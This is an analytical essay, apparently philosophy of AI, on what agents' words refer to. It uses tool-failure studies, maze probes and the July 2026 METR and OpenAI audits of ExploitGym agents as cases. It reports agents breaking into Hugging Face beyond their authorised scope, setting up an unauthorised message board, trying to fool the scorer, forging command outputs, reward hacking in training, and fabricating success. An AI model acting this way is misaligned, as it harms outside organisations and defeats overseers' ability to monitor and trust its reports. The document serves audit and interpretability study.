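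Yang and colleagues also presented the same false numbers as information from the user. Six models repeated them in 1.8% of cases, compared with 40.2% when the numbers came from the code tool. The two conditions differed in other ways, as the researchers note, but the models clearly weren't treating all incoming text alike. This doesn't show that their words connect with a computer, because the label marking a message as a tool result is also text.

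In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) studied a case closer to the tax file example. They gave data-analysis agents either true or false reports of the same source data. False reports lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points across 118 tasks. Retrying helped when the tool misreported only once, but when it kept misreporting, agents sometimes checked and still gave the wrong answer. Checking therefore isn't enough to show that an agent tracks the data.

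Both experiments kept the facts fixed and altered the report. It would also be worth changing the file while the tool keeps returning the old report, to see whether an agent ever checks when nothing looks wrong.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) finds that agents given persistently misleading tool results can do worse than agents given no results at all. In this respect, an agent that a tool connects to the world may be less reliable than one without that connection, even if its words have a better claim to refer to things.

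Tools may also fail openly. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agent Meltdowns*, using 2,000 runs with simulated errors such as missing files and unavailable web pages. In 65% of the runs, the agent did something the researchers classed as moderately or seriously unsafe or harmful, which included making false claims. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports to the user.

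Two of the runs show opposite responses to an error. In one, an agent asked for a data file and received an ordinary web page. It read the page's code as a table of data, calculated meaningless statistics and reported success. In the other, the agent made good use of a second route by trying other websites, and worked out that the fault affected only one of them. But it then got round the block and kept looking for a dataset that had never existed. Although it had identified the fault correctly, it was using "the dataset" as an empty name, as chemists once used "phlogiston".

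These results depend on the harness as well as the model. When GPT-5 ran inside Codex and a web file was missing, Jha and colleagues counted 80 significant false or unsupported claims in 120 runs. In three other harnesses, the counts for the same model were two, two and one.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) offers an explanation for such fabrications. In its tests, between 6% and 26% of the runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it had never obtained. The error usually began when the agent accepted the faulty data on first receiving it, before it had retried anything or strayed from its task.

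Requiring agents to check their work can make their claims of success more accurate. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents produced three-dimensional designs on a computer and said when they had finished. In a single attempt, they claimed success for 22 of 156 designs that looked valid but failed at least one requirement. When they had to measure the design before making any claim, this happened 5 times, and the share of their claims that were correct rose from 64% to 96%. But because the harness required the measurements, the improvement shows that the model can use a second source of evidence about a design, not that it would have looked for one.

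### Comparing an agent's moves with its internal map

An agent may act wrongly because its picture of its situation is inaccurate, or because it chooses badly despite an accurate one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish these causes by examining the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. They gave it a text map of a square maze, with one symbol per cell, and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time.

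A program worked out the best moves, so the researchers could score each step. The model chose a best move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes (seven cells wide) and 79% of the time in the largest (fifteen cells wide). Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which is evidence against the model using shortcuts such as always heading for one corner.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. A non-linear probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly, compared with 39% for a linear one. The non-linear probe recovered the walls only roughly, but its most likely positions for the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two steps from the true ones.

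The researchers next scored the same moves against these reconstructed maps and found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. They conclude that many of the model's errors come from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than in Othello-GPT. In open space, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so some errors will look correct on a blurred map by chance. The reconstructed maps also matched the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real mazes did, at about 83% against 87%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing the probe to pick one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed maps matched better than the real mazes, but extra candidates also make a match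 more likely.

They also tried to change the model's moves by altering its activations, as researchers had done with Othello-GPT. This worked only when they altered every layer at once, either where the model reads the maze or just before it outputs a move. Altering single layers where the probes had read the map had no effect. The probes may therefore be reading information that the model doesn't use in that form.

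In some mazes, the agent needed a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the usual implications of the word "key" influenced the model's actions even when the key was useless, which suggests that inferential semantics can shape what an agent does as well as what it says.

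The text map in this study was always accurate, so the experiment couldn't show whether the agent was tracking the map or the maze itself. The researchers could test this by leaving a wall off the map and letting the agent run into it. An agent that remembered the failed move and went another way would be responding to the maze the program was running, while one that tracked only the map would keep trying to walk through the wall.

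### Matching records with different causes

Sometimes nothing in an agent's record gives it a reason to check. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), researchers gave six agents email accounts, lasting memories and access to a chat server for two weeks. Twenty colleagues interacted with the agents, some helpfully and some trying to cause trouble. One copied the display name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In a new channel, with no earlier messages for comparison, Ash accepted this person as its owner and handed over control.

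Judging by the display name alone, Ash's record looked as it would have if its owner had written the messages. Anyone who could see which account sent them would have known that he hadn't. The natural description is that Ash's word for its owner still referred to the owner, with whom it had a history, and that Ash had mistaken a stranger for him. But a reader who had only the messages from the new channel couldn't tell that Ash had made a mistake.

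In another of Shapira's cases, two agents received an email from someone pretending to be their owner and rightly refused to believe it. But their check was circular, so they reached the right conclusion without a working independent way to verify it. An evaluator who scored only the outcome would have given them full marks.

An agent can also mistake something real for part of an exercise. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, which were meant to give them practice targets. If an agent mistook the organisations for those targets, its commands and the results it received could have looked the same as in a properly isolated test.

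The instructions given to such an agent might have introduced the phrase "the target" for an invented company, while its commands reached a real one. If reference follows the instructions, the phrase in the agent's reasoning refers to nothing, or to a fiction. If reference follows the entry and exit routes, the phrase refers to the real organisation, and the agent's belief that this organisation was part of a test is false. The second answer seems better once the agent has begun to receive information from the organisation and act on it. Either way, an investigator couldn't tell from a transcript whether the commands had reached a real organisation. They would need to know how the test network was set up, or to hear from the organisations.

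### Whether training on tasks counts as engagement

Davidson thought that meaning requires a past as well as present connections. Developers now give models a past of a sort by rewarding them for completing tasks with tools. After many attempts, a model's parameters depend partly on how actual files and tests behaved, not only on what people wrote about them.

Training on programming tasks seems to give a model a history of engagement, in a fairly literal sense, with the objects that words like "file" refer to. The model won't have a memory of the individual attempts, but adults don't remember learning the word "dog" either. This training adds nothing to the model's engagement with dogs.

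The history Davidson had in mind also included other speakers, and a program that checks answers isn't a speaker. Ordinary use comes closer to what he called triangulation. If a user tells a coding agent that it has run the wrong test, both can look at the file, and either may turn out to be wrong. These exchanges don't usually change the model's parameters, but they stay in its input for the rest of the session, and an agent with a lasting memory, like Ash, can draw on them weeks later. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that more learning now takes place while a model is in use. Davidson's swamp copy could acquire a history after the lightning strike, and there is no obvious reason why an agent couldn't do the same.

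It is less clear what this kind of training teaches a model to track. On the view that internal states get their content from what training selects for, a state is about the file if the model was rewarded for tracking the file. But when the tools' reports are always accurate, tracking the report earns the same reward. Training can favour the file over the report only if some reports are false and the model can detect this.

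Yang and colleagues tried something like this on a small scale. They trained three models on a mixture of true and false search results and rewarded correct answers in both cases. After training, one model repeated false results in 80.6% of cases, down from 83.1%, while the other two repeated them slightly more often. Rewarding correct answers didn't reliably teach these models to check whether a search result was true, though longer training, or tasks with better ways to check, might work.

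Many training environments are also simulations. *HERA* (2026), a paper on teaching agents when not to act, describes how to build one. A model reads a real service's documentation and generates a matching set of initial records. Another model writes tools that read and change those records, and automatic checks ensure, for example, that a failed command doesn't leave a record partly changed. The tools' output depends on the records, so an agent using them has entry and exit routes to those records.

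Whether acting in a simulation counts as engaging with what a word refers to depends on the word. A file on a simulated computer is still a file, because it stores data that programs can read and change. The same isn't true of a simulated customer. If an agent practises on an invented shop, its "refund" command changes a record, and a later search finds the change, but no money moves and no real customer is waiting for it.

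An agent whose only customers have been database records in a simulation probably doesn't use "customer" to mean a kind of record, because it had already learned the word from text by people who had real customers. Davidson's man learned "dog" from cogs, but if he had grown up reading books about dogs, it would be much less clear that his word applied to cogs. Practice in a simulation doesn't give the agent any dealings with customers, though. Those begin only when it goes to work in a real shop, even if its first refund there leaves the same entry in the log as its last one in training.

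## Two audits and what their records allowed auditors to conclude

To find out what an agent was trying to do, an investigator has to decide what its words were about. This problem arose in July 2026, when several hundred OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two audits followed in August. One was OpenAI's own technical report. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gave the results of an outside inquiry by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. The reports describe the same events but differ on what the agents were trying to achieve.

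The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". The instructions say that an agent will fail if it gets the flag any other way. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal evaluations.

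OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed signs of one another and set up an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

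### What each investigator could see

Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, at first without knowing which model was responsible. METR had the agents' messages and chains of thought. OpenAI also had records of how it trained the models.

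| Investigator | Main records | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 events on its own systems | The agents' reasoning, their messages to one another and, at first, the model's identity |
| METR | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Training records, access to the main model, and a little under 10% of the agents' activity on the board |
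| OpenAI | Transcripts from the test and from the models' training | An outside check on its account of the training |

In July, Fortune (2026) quoted an engineer who had worked on Hugging Face's report. He thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was cautiously finding out what it could do. Fortune wrote that the agents had been looking for answers to the test and may not have considered this cheating.

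The chains of thought count strongly against that last suggestion. METR searched 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged that what they were doing was unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. Someone with only Hugging Face's records could have seen every action these agents took there without learning that they often acknowledged it was unintended.

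### An answer the agents already had

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. One of them then extracted the real flag from its own target, and it matched the calculated one. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's automated scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so an agent could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks.

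Instead, the agents on the board spent days trying to deceive the scorer. METR attributes this to a false belief. The agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had got the flag in the intended way. They called an agent that had already seen the calculated flag "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would notice where the flag first appeared in that agent's transcript. Some warned new arrivals not to look at the flag.

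This resembles the false-belief stories that psychologists use with children. When a character looks for her chocolate in an empty cupboard, her behaviour makes sense only if she thinks it is there. The agents' behaviour is similarly hard to explain if they wanted a pass and knew how the scorer worked. A false belief about the scorer explains both the warnings and the long effort to get round a check that didn't exist.

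The agents also did things that would be pointless unless they wanted to understand the scorer. Some that were about to finish left behind scripts to send information to the board when the scorer ran. An agent that did this would have stopped running by then, so it couldn't use the information, and a fault in its script might have made it fail its task. One script did send back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

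That result also bears on what the agents' word "scorer" referred to. No scorer of the kind they described existed, so one might think the word was empty, like "phlogiston". But they used it for whatever would grade their work, and some of their information came from the real grading program. It therefore seems better to say that they had a false belief about a real scorer. (An agent that had only read the paper would have had a weaker connection to OpenAI's scorer, though its instructions did tell it that something would grade its work.)

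Any argument from what the agents didn't do is weakened because METR didn't look closely at their final submissions, and at least one agent seems to have decided that the calculated flag was probably good enough. Belief in a second check was common on the board, but agents may have varied widely in how confident they were.

### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were preoccupied with a scorer. METR concludes that most of them hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and gives the attack as an example of trying to find or steal a solution.

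METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive that the classifier detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
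| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the classifier had to choose a main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a solution. The agents already had the flag, so they didn't need to steal it. But an agent that expected the scorer to read its transcript could still have benefited from a worked example of getting the flag in the intended way. Records of earlier attempts might contain such an example and might also show how the scorer had judged it, so the same file could be useful to an agent for both reasons.

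Not all of METR's evidence points towards the scorer. One agent, which became a main coordinator of the attack, wrote that it might find earlier agents' logs for its exact task, and that even failed attempts "could have novel exploration". It seems to have still been looking for ideas about how to solve the task. METR quotes it to show that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them, and that may be the most accurate description of many of the 700.

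The best evidence for METR's reading is what the agents did before the attack. From the evening of 9 July until the attack, most of the activity on the board involved replacing the software under test, altering transcripts or interfering with the scoring, and the attack grew out of that work. Many of the agents were also already confident that their tasks were impossible, which would have made searching for a solution less attractive.

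The behaviour of one agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] after the name it used on the board, seems to fit a more specific aim. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected with the software under test, and sent other agents to look for a link. They found none, and it appeared to lose interest. This is what we would expect if it had that aim, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Similarly, activity on the board fell sharply on 12 July, but METR thinks something outside the agents' control had shut many of them down at once.

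### How far to trust the reasoning

A chain of thought is text that a model writes, so it can leave out or misdescribe what led to an action. It is more convincing when it predicts something else in the record. One agent had left a script meant to interfere with the scorer. In its chain of thought, it estimated that the script had more than a 10% chance of ruining its own run and would help only in the unlikely event that the flag was wrong. Consistent with this reasoning, it deleted the script minutes before submitting its work.

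In another case, the agents pressed one of their group to wreck its own task for an experiment. It wrote that its "gut" was against this but that fairness required it, and it apparently decided to go ahead. METR didn't confirm that it went ahead. This passage is more dramatic than the one about the script, but it is weaker evidence because nobody has checked it against what happened next.

The content of the reasoning also gives some reason to think it wasn't written to reassure a reader, since the agents wrote openly about cheating and faking evidence. They also seemed unconcerned that the scorer might read their reasoning, even while they worried about it reading their commands. METR doesn't know why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, so the agents may never have learned to be careful about what they wrote there.

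This gives an investigator more reason to believe a confession than to infer innocence from the lack of one. METR's searches found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about deceiving people. The agents may have had no interest in deceiving people, they may have acted on considerations they never wrote down, or the search may have missed the relevant passages. METR says it can't rule out stronger examples.

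The more basic problem with the rest of the transcript was that some agents found ways to falsify the record of which command had run or what it had returned. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, and its search had missed some cases. The cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to notice.

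A tool log usually lets an investigator check what an agent claims to have done. Some of the logs here were unreliable, and the agents' chain of thought helped investigators see this, because the agents wrote about their tests and celebrated when the tests worked. Investigators could check these two records against each other and against the message board, where agents announced their techniques and other agents reported trying them.

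The two audits seem to disagree about how far the tampering went. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. METR writes that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it had received from OpenAI. Both statements could be true if they concern different logs, but neither organisation explains the discrepancy, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

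METR's investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they used about $400,000 in free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. The model produced well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol, and the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a harmful change an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. When METR asked for a second review, Sol suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents had approved it.

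Anyone who doubts that a language model understands what it reads should also doubt summaries like these until somebody has checked them. The audit still has value, because a classifier can be useful without understanding anything if people compare a sample of its verdicts with the transcripts. METR did this where it could, but it didn't check the table of motives in detail, so the figure of 97 out of 100 deserves less confidence than the passages its investigators read themselves.

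### Learning the agents' language

Agents wrote the messages on the board as long strings of capital letters and abbreviations, often with little context, so METR's investigators had to work out what many of the terms meant. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, when they had many more transcripts, they learned that it was part of an agent's name.

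This was the kind of interpretation Davidson described, but the investigators began with a large advantage because most of the words were English. They could see who wrote a message, what that agent had just done and how others responded. At first they weren't sure that a name on the board always stood for the same agent. The fuller set of transcripts let them trace almost any message to the agent that posted it, and the names turned out to be mostly consistent.

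The agents had a similar problem with names, since anyone could post under any name. One agent posted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Some then began adding cryptographic signatures, which show that two messages came from the holder of the same key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. One agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature, so it may have treated the signature as a sign of authority rather than evidence of who wrote the message.

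"Poisoned" is a better test of whether the agents used a word consistently. On the board it meant that an agent had seen its flag in a way the scorer would supposedly punish. An auditor can check in a transcript whether an agent that called itself poisoned had really seen the flag. Agents that considered themselves poisoned were also more willing to risk their own tasks in experiments, and others used the label to put pressure on them. METR gives examples but doesn't say how many cases there were. If this pattern held across hundreds of transcripts, it would be good evidence that the word marked a real difference between agents, whether or not the agents understood it.

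The investigators couldn't interpret some expressions. In a message about faking a command's output, an agent asked for a way to "bind" the "forge", and METR says it doesn't know what this meant. METR could still say with some confidence what the technique did, because agents had tested it and the results were in the transcripts. Auditors can sometimes understand what an agent is doing without understanding everything it writes.

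### What the training records added

According to The Decoder, METR had argued earlier that a full investigation should ask whether bad behaviour could be traced to particular training runs that had reinforced it. The scope OpenAI agreed for METR's investigation did not cover that question. OpenAI studied the question by reviewing the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past runs.

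The audit found that cheating had increased during training, mostly in the form of looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files. Attempts to explore systems that were not part of the task had also increased. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward.

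The message board had precedents too. In May, an agent in training that needed a missing file left a note in a shared software store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents later found notes like this and added their own. In one of the training runs that OpenAI reviewed, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data without permission, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from training in which agents had an official tool for working together.

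An investigator who knew about these findings would have thought it more likely, before reading any transcripts from July, that agents with impossible tasks would explore their surroundings and ask each other for help. The findings also offer a less flattering explanation for the agents' apparent altruism. METR found that agents often helped others at some disadvantage to themselves, and noticed none trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. But a researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

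It is less clear that the training records can show what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. A model often rewarded for finding answers online would probably look for them again, which favours OpenAI's reading. But in July the agents already had the flag and believed the scorer would reject it. A general tendency to look up answers doesn't explain why they spent so much time on the scorer. To explain that, an investigator needs to know what they read and wrote that week.

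Finding that a behaviour increased also doesn't show why it increased. OpenAI reports that some agents earned rewards for exploiting their environment, which is a plausible cause. A direct test would be to repeat the training without those rewards and see whether the behaviour still increased. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, and METR didn't check OpenAI's claims about training.

### A log of beliefs and goals

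Both audits describe agents as believing, wanting and trying. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) calls for methods to find out such things systematically by identifying a system's *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is raining, and a propositional attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing it, wanting it or thinking it 25% likely.

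Knowing which concepts are active inside a model isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, which would record all the most relevant attitudes in a system over time. He regards this as a long-term project but thinks partial progress should be possible.

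A chain of thought falls short of a thought log because it contains only what the model puts into words, and somebody still has to decide whether a sentence expresses a belief, a guess or a supposition for the sake of argument. Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its parameters. The agents' belief about the scorer doesn't fit neatly into either category. They acquired it during the test, from the paper or from one another, so when they weren't using it, it may have been stored mainly as text in their input.

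Suppose somebody tried to write a log for one agent in the attack. METR's and OpenAI's readings suggest two candidates, which are simplified here.

| | Log based on METR's reading | Log based on OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Learn how the scorer works | Find a solution to copy |
| Belief about Hugging Face | Its private records may describe the scorer | Its private records may contain a solution |
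| Next action | Search the private records | Search the private records |
| Action after receiving the scorer's code | Stop searching | Continue searching |

The agent does the same thing next in both logs, but the logs imply different results for an experiment. An examiner could restart the agent from the same point, give it the scorer's code and see whether it kept searching. The code would have to include the check that the agent expected, or the agent would submit its flag. But METR had no access to the model that most of the agents ran on, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. A test on GPT-5.6 Sol would be possible, but it would give only indirect evidence about the other model.

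### When several logs fit

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises a deeper objection to thought logging. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might fit all the evidence, even if the interpreter assumes that the agent is ideally rational. There would then be no single correct log, and a log's contents would depend partly on the choices of whoever wrote it.

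The abstract gives no worked example, but a standard point in decision theory shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to search a dataset. On one interpretation, it thinks there is a 10% chance that the dataset describes the scorer, and values that information at 50 points. On another, it thinks the chance is 50% and values the information at 10 points. The expected value is the same either way:

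0.1 × 50 = 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Both interpretations predict that the agent will search if the cost is less than 5 points. An examiner might try to tell them apart by offering the agent 4 points if the dataset describes the scorer. The offer should be worth 0.4 points to the agent on the first interpretation and 2 on the second. But the examiner could still keep the second interpretation by assuming that each point is worth only a fifth as much to the agent if the dataset describes the scorer, and 1.8 times as much if it doesn't. The offer is then worth 0.5 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.4 points on that interpretation too.

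The same adjustment works for every choice. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the agent gives to a situation *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) the value of doing *a* in that situation. For any other probabilities *q*(*s*), as long as none of them is zero, define a new value

*v*(*a*, *s*) = *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) / *q*(*s*).

Then *q*(*s*) × *v*(*a*, *s*) = *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) in every situation, so each action has the same expected value as before. An observer could not determine from the agent's choices which pair of beliefs and values it has.

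Most people would reject the second interpretation because it is bizarre for an agent to value a prize less just because a dataset describes the scorer. That is a good reason, but it relies on an assumption about what agents reasonably value, as Davidson's principle of charity does. The abstract concludes that defenders of thought logging must either justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation, or give up the idea that attitudes are whatever best makes sense of an agent's behaviour and internal organisation.

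Looking inside the model might help. Chalmers notes that David Lewis's version of radical interpretation starts from all the physical facts about a person, whereas Davidson's uses only behaviour. If researchers found an internal quantity that rose when the agent received evidence about the dataset and that affected many unrelated choices, they would have some reason to call it a probability. But they would still be choosing the interpretation that explains the mechanism most simply.

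This kind of indeterminacy may do little harm in an audit. Two logs that match on every possible action, including actions under new instructions and with new information, also match on which precautions would work. The disagreement between METR and OpenAI is different because their readings imply different remedies. Developers should make solutions harder to find if the agents wanted solutions. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer, telling them how it works and removing the impossible tasks might help more.

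### Beliefs that hold in more than one setting

Friedman and Duede would start by studying a model's behaviour in many settings, and also use tools for looking inside it. They call this "ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis". They compare it with an argument in neuroscience that researchers can't understand the brain by studying its parts without also studying behaviour carefully. One use is to distinguish belief from mere acceptance, since only acceptance should vary with the practical stakes.

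An agent might have avoided the flag because it was convinced that the scorer would read its transcript, or because it assumed so to be safe, since being wrong would mean failing the task. An examiner could tell some agents that a failed submission would carry no penalty and that they could try again. A cautious agent should then submit the flag, while a convinced one might still consider it a waste of time. The examiner could also ask both for their best estimate of how the scorer worked and compare the answers.

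Friedman and Duede also note that a system may have *fragmented* beliefs, with different settings bringing out different beliefs. A model might treat an action as unauthorised when a user asks about it directly, but act as if it were permitted when a thousand other agents are doing it. No single transcript would then show what "the model" believes. METR's inquiry concentrated on about a week of one test, and its scope excluded whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

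After the incident, OpenAI created a test that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products could reduce the rate by more than 99%. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on context, but it doesn't show whether the new instructions changed the agents' aims or only which actions they considered acceptable. OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary.

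### How much understanding an audit needs

Chalmers wants thought logging to avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds, so he allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, though few people would say it believes or wants anything. An auditor can use "belief" in a similarly modest way, for a state that carries information, guides action and changes with evidence.

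On that standard, the claim that the agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts is fairly well supported. It explains what they wrote and did over several days, including behaviour that made no sense given how the scorer worked. Searle could accept all this and still deny that the agents understood the word "scorer", but that wouldn't change what anyone should expect the agents to do next.

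But even this modest claim requires some connection between the agents' words and the world. METR took "scorer" to mean the program that graded the test and "Hugging Face" to mean the company. If those readings had been wrong, the agents' reasoning wouldn't have matched what they did next. The match supports METR's readings, but only for words that affected the agents' actions.

A monitor can flag misbehaviour without explaining it. OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A monitor could raise such an alert by detecting that a transcript resembled earlier cases of cheating, without determining whether the agent wanted solutions or information about the scorer. But this is OpenAI's own claim about a system it revised and greatly expanded after seeing what had gone wrong, so it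 isn't strong evidence of how well the system would detect a new kind of incident.

Some of the audits' moral language requires more evidence. METR writes that agents realised the attack was "out of scope and unethical". An examiner can easily test whether an agent recognises that something is out of scope by changing what the instructions authorise and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. It is harder to test whether the agent recognises that something is unethical, because models learn from a great deal of text in which people express misgivings before doing something wrong, and an agent might repeat such misgivings without their affecting what it does. METR found that the agents' ethical concerns only rarely limited their actions.

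There were exceptions. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected for the same reason, and the first decided not to send the email. The concern seems to have affected what happened, so this case is better evidence that the agents' words played a role in their decisions than misgivings followed by an attack, however many there were. An auditor could test this further by removing the objection and running the agent again. If it then sent the email, the objection had made a difference, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether the agent saw anything wrong with manipulating people.
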